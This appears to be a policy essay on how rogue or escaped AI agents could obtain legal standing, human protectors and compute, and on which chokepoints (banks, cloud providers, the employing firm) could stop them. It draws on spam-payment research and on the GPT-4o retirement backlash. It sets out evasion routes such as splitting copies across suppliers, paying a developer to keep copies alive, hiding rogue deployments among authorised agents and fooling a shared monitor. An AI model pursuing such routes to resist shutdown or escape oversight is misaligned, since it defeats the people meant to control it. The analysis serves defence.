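PrivatBank's former owners held the money, so the bank had to spend almost nine years in court to get a final judgment against them. With an AI agent, the burden of going to court usually falls on the agent instead, because a developer can shut down an agent running on the developer's own machines without asking a judge. The agent would have to sue to prevent the shutdown, and it cannot sue.

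No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The study discusses *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, so the airline remained responsible for what its chatbot had written.

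An authorised agent acts in its firm's name. If a furniture company's agent orders timber, the company owes the money and can sue if the timber never arrives. A friendly judge would protect the company's claims, and the agent would benefit only while the company kept using it. A rogue deployment on the company's machines has no legal claims, and the company can take back the chips it has diverted.

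An outside agent has more reason to want a legal identity. It may have to rent servers from a company that requires a contract, or pay a person to open an account. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents already hire people for physical tasks. A person who agrees to hold $50,000 for an agent could keep it, and no court would hear the agent's complaint. An expropriator's nominee could do the same, but the expropriator could sue if willing to explain where the money came from.

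A court could also protect an outside agent indirectly. Suppose an agent's developer asks a foreign host to shut the agent down, and the host refuses because a customer has paid for the server. The developer might have to sue the host. If a local judge sided with the host to protect the human customer's contract, the agent could keep running for years.

### A company directed by an algorithm

Company law may already give an agent a way to hold property. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that the operating agreement of a US limited liability company, which sets out how the company makes decisions, could give legal effect to an algorithm's output. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) explains that the law on forming such a company does not explicitly require human agency. In theory, a founder could sign an agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular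 program directs. The company could then own a bank balance or lease a server in its own name.

This is still an argument about how to read statutes, and a judge who disliked the result might read them differently. The company would also need a bank willing to serve it, and finding one is already the hard part for a human with a shell company. Having a company would also make the agent easier for the authorities to reach. Depending on the judge, a court could protect the company's property or freeze it, and the state could dissolve the company.

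### Limited legal personality

Some scholars would give agents a legal status of their own. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, the legal theorist Visa Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties and capacities that a legislature can combine in different ways. For example, a legislature could require an agent to carry insurance without letting it own land. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh suggested in 2025 that agents could sue and be sued in their own name.

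Qu and colleagues give a practical reason for granting an agent limited legal personality. If an agent has changed its own code, made copies of itself and lost contact with its developer, a victim may be unable to prove which human is responsible, so a court may have nobody to order to pay. If the agent had limited personality, a court could fine it or order it to stop an activity, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond in advance. None of this would imply that the agent had human-like rights.

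Lawyers disagree about who should pay when the agent can't. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a proposal to make the AI a legal person with compulsory insurance and hold its human creators liable only for egregious conduct. Critics reply that this would shield developers and users from liability by letting them blame the AI for harm they caused or profited from. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that victims could win their cases and find that the AI owned nothing.

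Suppose an owner sets up an agent as a legal person with €10,000. Over a year the agent earns €300,000, which the owner withdraws, and then it causes €1 million of damage. If the owner has no further liability, the victims get €10,000 and the owner keeps €300,000. Compulsory insurance for €500,000 would raise the victims' share to €510,000, but almost half the damage would still be uncompensated and the owner would still have the profit. Courts can sometimes make an ordinary company's owners pay what it owes, but victims would have to prove that their case was one of the exceptions.

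*How to Count AIs* proposes the "A-corp", a company that serves as the legal identity of the agents acting for it. An ordinary company can sometimes escape responsibility by showing that an employee exceeded their authority. An A-corp could not use this defence for its agents' actions, because they would have no legal identity apart from it. But its owners, like those of an ordinary company, would not be liable for its debts, so they could still withdraw the profits and leave it with too little to pay its victims.

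The shield objection has had some influence on policy. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but a 2019 report to the European Commission cautioned against it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites the legal scholar Baeyaert's observation that the EU has since withdrawn the idea, along with a proposed directive on AI liability. Air Canada's defence suggests that companies would use the shield if they had one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls the airline's argument quite predictable and warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it.

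Qu and colleagues try to keep the benefits of a legal identity for AI agents without shielding the people behind them from liability. Under their proposal, courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, and people who materially enable or profit from the agent would still be liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. The liability of these people looks easier to enforce. A court can't seize bitcoin from an agent that refuses to hand over the key, so a bond held by a human custodian would be safer than a right to seize the money later.

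The right to sue would matter most to an agent seeking control. If an agent could hold a server lease and ask a judge to enforce it, a compliant court would become useful to it for the first time. A legislature could prevent this by making agents pay for damage without letting them sue.

### Who loses when an agent stops

A minister can keep an expropriator out of prison by influencing a prosecutor, but an AI agent cannot be imprisoned. Its developer may shut it down or retrain it by changing its weights so that it behaves differently. The developer can do either without a prosecutor, so an official who blocks a criminal case protects the agent only if the case was needed to stop it. Someone who can keep the agent running, or persuade a company to do so, would protect it better.

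People may protect an AI agent without a bribe or a secret agreement, because they would lose something if it stopped. Its owner might earn money from it, staff might depend on it for their work, and users might be fond of it. An authorised agent has the most protectors of this kind, since the firm chose to use it. A rogue deployment on the same machines has few or none of its own, but it may benefit from managers' reluctance to halt the useful agents it hides among.

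An outside agent could pay its protector. Qu and colleagues describe a system in which each copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs. When the balance passes a threshold, the copy sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. This gives the developer a reason to help the copies survive, perhaps by renting servers for them or answering complaints under a human name. The arrangement resembles an insider's instalments to a corrupt official, and the help would probably stop when the payments did.

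### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The best-documented case of people protecting an AI model began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. One user wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and the post received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that Sunday to bring the model back, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that it had returned by the following Tuesday. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their work, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

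*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, for example by calling it a friend, about 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts. People who post under a protest hashtag are also unlikely to be typical ChatGPT users, so the percentages describe only the campaign.

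The protest delayed the model's removal but did not prevent it. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said it had restored the model for paying users who needed more time to adapt their work and who liked its warmth, and that newer models now offered more of what they wanted. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on schedule, 190 days after first removing it. By then so few people used the model that they had lost most of the commercial influence that had won them the delay.

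The campaign continued without success. Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In October a supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI could refuse a request for continued service at any time, but it could not take back published weights. A user campaign could therefore get a model the kind of independence that an agent would otherwise have to steal. OpenAI has not agreed, and plans to remove GPT-4o from its service for developers on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

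Some people at OpenAI had reason to want GPT-4o retired. The company had withdrawn an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called the model insufficiently aligned in a public post that November. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern.

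The protest is evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o, but not that the model had a plan to avoid retirement. Lai and Wu studied what users wrote and did not examine whether GPT-4o encouraged them to write it. Training that favours answers people like can produce a model they will miss, even if the model does nothing to prevent its retirement. Evidence of a plan might include the model bringing up its own retirement without being asked, or urging users to complain.

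### Other protectors

Users' attachment alone does not keep a service open. Lai cites research on Soulmate, a companion chatbot whose users grieved when it closed. Some turned to another service and tried to recreate the personality they remembered, but they could not take the model that had produced it with them. OpenAI, by contrast, could restore GPT-4o quickly because it still had the weights and the machines, and because some of the people complaining were paying customers.

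Users tried to keep GPT-4o, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports similar complaints in November 2026, when OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.2. Developers can expect some opposition whenever they retire a popular model, even for safety reasons.

Staff can also keep agents running for the sake of their own work. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue despite an alert because they had a test to finish and misjudged the danger. Nothing suggests that they were trying to protect the agents or that the agents had influenced them.

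A state would be the strongest protector, because it could supply chips and power and ignore requests from abroad. No state is publicly known to have sheltered an AI agent from its developer, but the Binance theft suggests why one might want to. If TRM is right, North Korea already supports itself partly by stealing cryptocurrency, so an agent that could steal or earn more would be useful to it. But a state that ran the agent would control its chips and could shut it down as easily as the developer once could.

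The table compares what an expropriator needs with the nearest counterpart for an AI agent.

| What an expropriator needs | Nearest counterpart for an AI agent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| A haven that hides who owns the money | A cryptocurrency wallet that needs no name | The agent must keep spending, its payments are public, and stablecoin issuers can freeze its coins. An agent on its firm's machines needs no money of its own. |
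| A haven that ignores foreign claims | A host that ignores requests to shut the agent down | A bank can protect money by leaving it alone, but a host has to keep supplying chips and power. |
| A court that leaves the taking in place | A company or person that holds contracts and property for the agent | The agent has no claims of its own, and a developer can stop an agent on its own machines without going to court. |
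| An official who prevents prosecution | Owners, staff, users or a state that would lose if the agent stopped | The agent faces shutdown or retraining instead of prison. Its protectors may act from attachment or self-interest without any agreement with it. |

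## Which chokepoints work, and who holds them

A chokepoint is a supplier or checkpoint that an actor cannot easily avoid and that can refuse it service, monitor it or cut it off. Possible chokepoints include a bank that can freeze an expropriator's account and a host that can shut down an agent's server. In practice, many such suppliers stop very little, because the customer can go elsewhere or the supplier does not want to act.

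### Five tests

A supplier makes a good chokepoint if it passes five tests:

- The actor cannot do without what it supplies.
- Few others supply the same thing, and switching to one of them is slow or expensive.
- The supplier can tell whom it is serving.
- It can cut the customer off quickly.
- It wants to.

The table applies these tests to six suppliers. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

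| Supplier | Hard to do without | Few alternatives | Knows whom it serves | Quick to cut off | Wants to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Yes for an expropriator, partly for an agent with a crypto wallet | Partly: many banks, but few take risky customers | Partly: a shell company can hide the owner | Yes | Depends on fines and on the bank's own government |
| Company-formation firms | Partly | No | Often not: many don't ask | No: the company outlives the firm's refusal | Rarely |
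| Courts | Yes for an expropriator whose claims they must respect, no for most agents | Yes: few courts have power over any one asset | Yes, once a claimant brings evidence | A freezing order takes days, a final judgment years | Depends on the law and on who influences the judges |
| Cloud providers | Yes for an agent without other hardware | Partly: three giants and many small firms | Partly: they know the account, not whether an agent is using it | Yes | Usually, after a complaint |
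| Credential issuers | Yes, for access to their own systems | Yes | Partly: a thief looks like the real user | Yes, once revocation takes effect | Usually, once they know |
| The firm employing the agent | Yes, while the agent works there | Yes | Yes, but not always what the agent is doing | Yes, though other work may stop too | Not if the agent is earning money |

A supplier that passes four tests can still be useless if it fails the fifth. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that at least three prominent Chinese banks served as havens for counterfeiters who sold to Western customers. The banks could have frozen the money they held, but they had little reason to because legal cooperation between China and Western countries was poor.

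Willingness is also the test that a legislature can change most directly, by making suppliers liable for harm their customers cause. *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring AI agents to show proof of registration in economically significant transactions, and businesses to check it. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. This would give many businesses a reason to check, but they would still have to realise that their customer was an agent.

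### Twenty applications and twelve months

Two invented examples show why the same quality of checking can work badly against an expropriator and well against an agent.

Suppose an expropriator wants an anonymous company and approaches twenty suppliers, each of which independently refuses bad applicants 90% of the time. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the expropriator has an 88% chance of success. If each supplier refuses 99% of the time, that chance falls to 18%. The 90% rate is plausible, since roughly nine in ten approaches in the shell company experiments failed to produce an offer without identification.

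An expropriator needs only one supplier to agree. If nineteen others refuse, the expropriator loses little more than the time spent emailing them. Once one agrees, the company may last for years without anyone checking it again.

If an agent rents chips by the month and the supplier has a 10% chance of detecting it each month, the agent has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of going undetected for a year. Having to pass the check again every month favours the agent's overseer, because even a check that misses the agent nine times out of ten will usually catch it within a year.

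The contrast is not absolute, because banks also review existing accounts. An agent that loses its supplier may also find another. Suppose it can apply to twenty new suppliers each time someone detects it, and can move before it has to stop running. Its chance of lasting the year then depends heavily on how those suppliers treat it:

| What happens after detection | Chance of finding a new supplier | Chance of lasting the year |
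|---|---|---|
| No supplier will take the agent | 0% | 28% |
| Twenty suppliers each refuse 99% of the time | 18% | 36% |
| Twenty suppliers each refuse 90% of the time | 88% | 86% |

With lax suppliers, monthly detection hardly matters, since the agent nearly always finds somewhere else to go.

All these figures assume that the checks are independent. If the twenty suppliers instead use one screening service that misses 10% of bad applicants, they will all make the same decision about any given applicant, so the expropriator's chance of success falls from 88% to 10%. To get the same result with independent checks, each supplier would have to refuse about 99.5% of bad applicants.

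Correlation between months has the opposite effect. If the chip supplier looks for the same sign every month and the agent has learned not to show it, the later checks add nothing. In the extreme case, an agent that passes in January passes every month, and its chance of lasting the year rises from 28% to 90%. An overseer would therefore want suppliers to share the names of customers they have caught, but to keep changing how they look for new ones.

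### Following the money behind spam

The best measurements of a chokepoint come from research on spam that advertises cheap pills, imitation watches and pirated software. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced everything a spammer needs to turn an email into money. The aim was to find the stage with the fewest alternatives, where switching is hardest.

Between August and October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Some came from anti-spam companies and some from infected computers that they ran under controlled conditions. Software visited the sites, grouped similar pages and matched them to the affiliate programs behind them. An affiliate program runs the shop, takes payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50% of the sale.

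To see who handled the money, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. In a card payment, the customer's bank sends money through a network such as Visa to the merchant's bank, and the transaction record identifies the merchant's bank. The card issuer gave the researchers those records. Seventy-six purchases were authorised, and 56 went through to final payment. To avoid breaking the law, the researchers ordered only herbal and over-the-counter products from the pharmacies and bought only software they already had a licence for.

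Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. This percentage is weighted by how much spam promoted each program. It is based on the assumption that all of a program's sites used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the purchases.

Other stages were concentrated too. A single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a spammer who lost a name could buy another for under a dollar, and web hosting cost as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account, by contrast, took at least five days and often weeks to get, and the provider held back some of the merchant's money as security. When Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, many programs had changed banks, but they found only one bank they had not seen before.

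The 2011 paper "Click Trajectories" proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the merchant banks it had identified as serving spam-advertised stores, at least for the kinds of goods those stores sold. A few test purchases could update the blacklist faster than a spam affiliate program could open a new merchant account. Nobody had then tried this against spam, although US card issuers already blocked some payments for online gambling.

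### What happened when payment was cut off

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began filing complaints based on test purchases. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs over two years and knew which merchant accounts the brand owners had reported. Nearly every reported account stopped appearing in purchases within a month.

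The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from a program that had stopped using an account.

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 | 5 |
| Went through a different bank | 84 | 33 |
| No further purchase succeeded | 34 | 10 |

Complaints made it much harder for a program to stay with its bank, but did less to put it out of business. For 21% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of those without, no later purchase from the program succeeded. The results differed greatly between products. Among software sellers, purchases stopped succeeding for 6 of 16 reported accounts, compared with 8 of 44 unreported ones. Among pharmacies, the share was slightly lower after a complaint, at 4 of 32, so most of them moved to another bank. The numbers are small, and the comparison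 is not a controlled experiment because the brand owners chose which accounts to report.

The software campaign worked because one brand owner targeted every program and every new account. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, said in Krebs on Security (2012) that the campaign had all but shut down the trade in pirated brand-name software. McCoy and colleagues quote a Russian forum participant who wrote that all the software programs had closed. But at least two survived by dropping the complaining company's products, so it had no grounds for further complaints.

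The pharmacies faced less coordinated pressure and had more ways to avoid it. Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid infringing the trademark. Others disguised their sales with false product codes. About 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code when the research began in 2010, but by 2012 around 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. One program selling software ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

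Pharmacies also tried to screen out the test buyers by asking new customers for photo identification. This drove away real customers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders now went through.

Thin profit margins help explain why the pressure hurt. Savage (2013) put one such business's profit at 16.3% of revenue. Providers of high-risk merchant accounts commonly held back 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a program that lost its account could lose that money too. A pharmacy program's manager quoted by Krebs on Security said Visa had begun imposing fines of $25,000 for every domain selling certain branded drugs. Some banks then refused pharmacy business altogether. The banks' willingness to act had been the missing condition in 2010, and the fines changed that.

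The cut-off did not end the trade in counterfeits. *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks* (Jacob, 2018) describes later research by Damon McCoy and others on specialist firms that set up shell companies and bank accounts for counterfeit merchants. These firms tried to block test purchases. McCoy still thought payments were the best place to intervene, because a shell company and bank account cost far more to replace than a website.

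The spam case is an imperfect guide to AI agents, because the merchants depended on customers who would not change how they paid. In a reply to a reader of Krebs on Security, Savage wrote that cards brought in 96% of one large pharmacy program's revenue. Programs that lost card payments tried bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, but their sales fell by about 90% because American shoppers wouldn't use the alternatives. He noted that desperate buyers were an exception, such as ransomware victims, who will learn an unfamiliar payment method to get their files back.

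An agent renting chips, like a desperate buyer, will use whatever payment method a supplier accepts, so a card network's refusal would only inconvenience it. But an agent that earns its money by selling to the public depends on card payments, as pill merchants do, and losing them could put it out of business.

### Can suppliers stop an agent from buying compute?

AI safety researchers disagree about how hard it would be to keep an escaped agent from buying compute. Some accept that an agent could get money through fraud or theft but think it would be fairly easy to stop the agent from spending it on chips. Suppliers could demand identification, and an agent that runs many copies to earn more also leaves more evidence for investigators to find.

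Others reply that some suppliers rent out eight-chip servers and ask few questions, and that if they stopped, the agent could use privately owned chips or a human accomplice. It could also divide its copies into groups with different names and suppliers, so that finding one group would not expose the rest.

Recent studies mostly support this reply for small rentals. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that requests to run a model are small, numerous and often sent by software, which makes customer checks harder than for large training jobs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a customer refused by one supplier can split its work among others or go abroad, and each supplier's records cover only its own customers. Software can often tell AI training from other work in a cooperative data centre, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their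 work.

Monitoring customers for unusual computing use may not help much either. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a cloud company could notice a customer using unusually large amounts of inference to search for software flaws. This might work in principle, but ordinary customers may soon use just as much.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that agents calling a hosted model are easier to trace than those running their own copy, because every call leaves a record tied to an account. Criminals accept this exposure because hosted models are convenient and the most capable. The study cites a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, and a lone hacker who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies. In both cases people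 directed the agents, and the account records did not prevent the attacks.

A stricter system could cover small users too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how countries could enforce an agreement to limit AI, and which parts of that enforcement would fail as dangerous systems came to need less compute. Controls on declared chips would hold up fairly well. If every AI chip is in a monitored facility that inspectors can reach, a user with sixteen chips is no harder to stop than a large one. But finding undeclared chips becomes intractable as the hidden facility gets smaller. No government has such a system today. The proposal also covers only specialised AI chips, so an agent could avoid it by running slowly on ordinary processors.

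Those who think a small agent could keep finding chips generally accept that governments and suppliers could keep it from getting a large share of the world's supply. The dispute is over whether anyone could keep every copy of the agent from getting chips. That question matters only if a few small agents can do serious harm.

Qu and colleagues expect central control to make independent agents rarer but not to eliminate them, and they argue that even rare ones could matter a great deal. They cite early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains as precedents, all of which began on the fringe. They also doubt that legal liability would deter everyone, because a developer might release an agent anonymously or lose control of it.

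The precedents partly support measures that limit a threat without eliminating it. A botnet is dangerous because it contains thousands of machines, and blockchains became important after millions of people had used them. A measure that kept either one small would have prevented most of its effects. Spam merchants still exist, but brand owners and Visa made it much harder for them to do business. If a hundred agents each do €1 million of damage a year, a policy that eliminates 90 of them prevents €90 million of it, even though ten remain.

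That calculation assumes that damage is roughly proportional to the number of agents. It fails if one agent could cause a catastrophe from a single server, for example by finding and exploiting a flaw in critical software. Qu and colleagues' point about rarity is strongest in that case. Reducing the number of agents would then delay a catastrophe and make it less likely, but would not remove the danger.

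Qu and colleagues recommend measures that would make independent agents rarer. Cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns in automated server rental, and websites could add costs for fully automated customers or require proof that a human is present. These measures all depend on suppliers the agent doesn't control, so they do nothing about an agent that doesn't need outside suppliers.

### When the only chokepoint is the firm

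Outside suppliers get no chance to refuse an authorised agent, because the firm employing it provides everything it needs. A cloud company that checks its customers will find a real business with a good payment record. If the agent diverts some of that business's chips to its own purposes, the supplier still sees the same customer using the same chips.

The firm itself is extremely well placed to stop the agent. As long as the agent remains inside the firm, it has no other source of access, and the firm can revoke that access within minutes. But the firm also chose the agent and profits from its work, so it has reasons not to monitor it closely.

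Suppose an agent saves the furniture company €50,000 a month. Pausing it for a week to investigate something odd would cost about €11,500. The managers think there is a 1% chance of a serious problem, which would cost the company €1 million. Their expected loss from carrying on is €10,000, so they let the agent run. If the problem would also cost outsiders €4 million, the total expected loss is €50,000, far more than the cost of a pause, so the decision that makes sense for the company is bad for everybody else.

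Firms may also find it harder over time to know what their agents are doing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automating AI development could weaken human oversight and make accidents and misuse harder to identify. An agent might sabotage safety work or plant malware in the firm's development systems, then run unapproved copies on the firm's servers. The danger could come from a rogue employee as well as from an agent with its own goals. METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small deployments of this kind in early 2026, so a firm cannot assume it knows about every agent it is running.

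One remedy is to divide the firm's control among several teams. One could allocate chips, another could issue credentials and a third could guard the model weights, so a rogue deployment would have to get past all three. If each team independently misses 10% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But if all three rely on the same monitoring model, and the agent can fool it, close to one attempt in ten may succeed. Staff who answer to the same executive also share a reason to ignore a rogue deployment.

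PrivatBank had the same weakness, and pursued its missing money only after the state had replaced its managers. For an AI company, the milder equivalent is an outsider who can see what the agents are doing and has the authority to order a pause. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss has no such authority, and a regulator that may have it usually relies on the company for information.

### What tight control costs

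Customer checks collect a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how cloud companies would record a large customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a 2024 objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that such checks conflict with other regulations, including privacy rules.

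Monitoring what customers do with the chips is more intrusive. A cloud company could limit the intrusion by using software to examine only selected users. Customers with sensitive work might insist on confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner. This would also hide an agent's activity, unless engineers found a way to detect misuse without revealing the data.

Honest customers also bear most of the burden of false alarms. Suppose a million customers rent compute, ten of them are rogue agents, and a check catches 90% of the agents while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The check flags nine agents and about 10,000 honest customers, or more than 1,100 for each agent caught. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about 111 honest customers flagged per agent caught. Large companies have staff to answer a supplier's questions, but the delay could end a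 project for a student or a small start-up.

Chokepoints also give power to whoever holds them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies log all access under verified identities and deny large amounts of compute to anyone without approval. Regulators would inspect the companies' records, and the system could support an international pause in AI development. A government with these powers could stop a dangerous project, but it could also cut off a critic or favour a domestic company over foreign competitors. The largest cloud companies develop AI themselves, so they would vet some of their own rivals.

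Speed adds to this power. Savage praised the campaign against spam merchants because it required only a test purchase and a complaint to Visa, not a judge. The merchant's bank could contest a complaint, but it risked fines itself and had little reason to defend a doubtful customer. An honest merchant might have lost its account the same way if a brand owner wrongly accused it. A right to a hearing would protect such merchants but would also give dishonest ones time to move their money.

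Shared checks make mistakes more serious. If twenty suppliers each independently refuse 1% of honest customers by mistake, almost everyone finds a supplier within two or three tries. If all twenty use the same list, they all refuse the same 1%, which in a market of a million honest customers leaves 10,000 people and businesses without a supplier.
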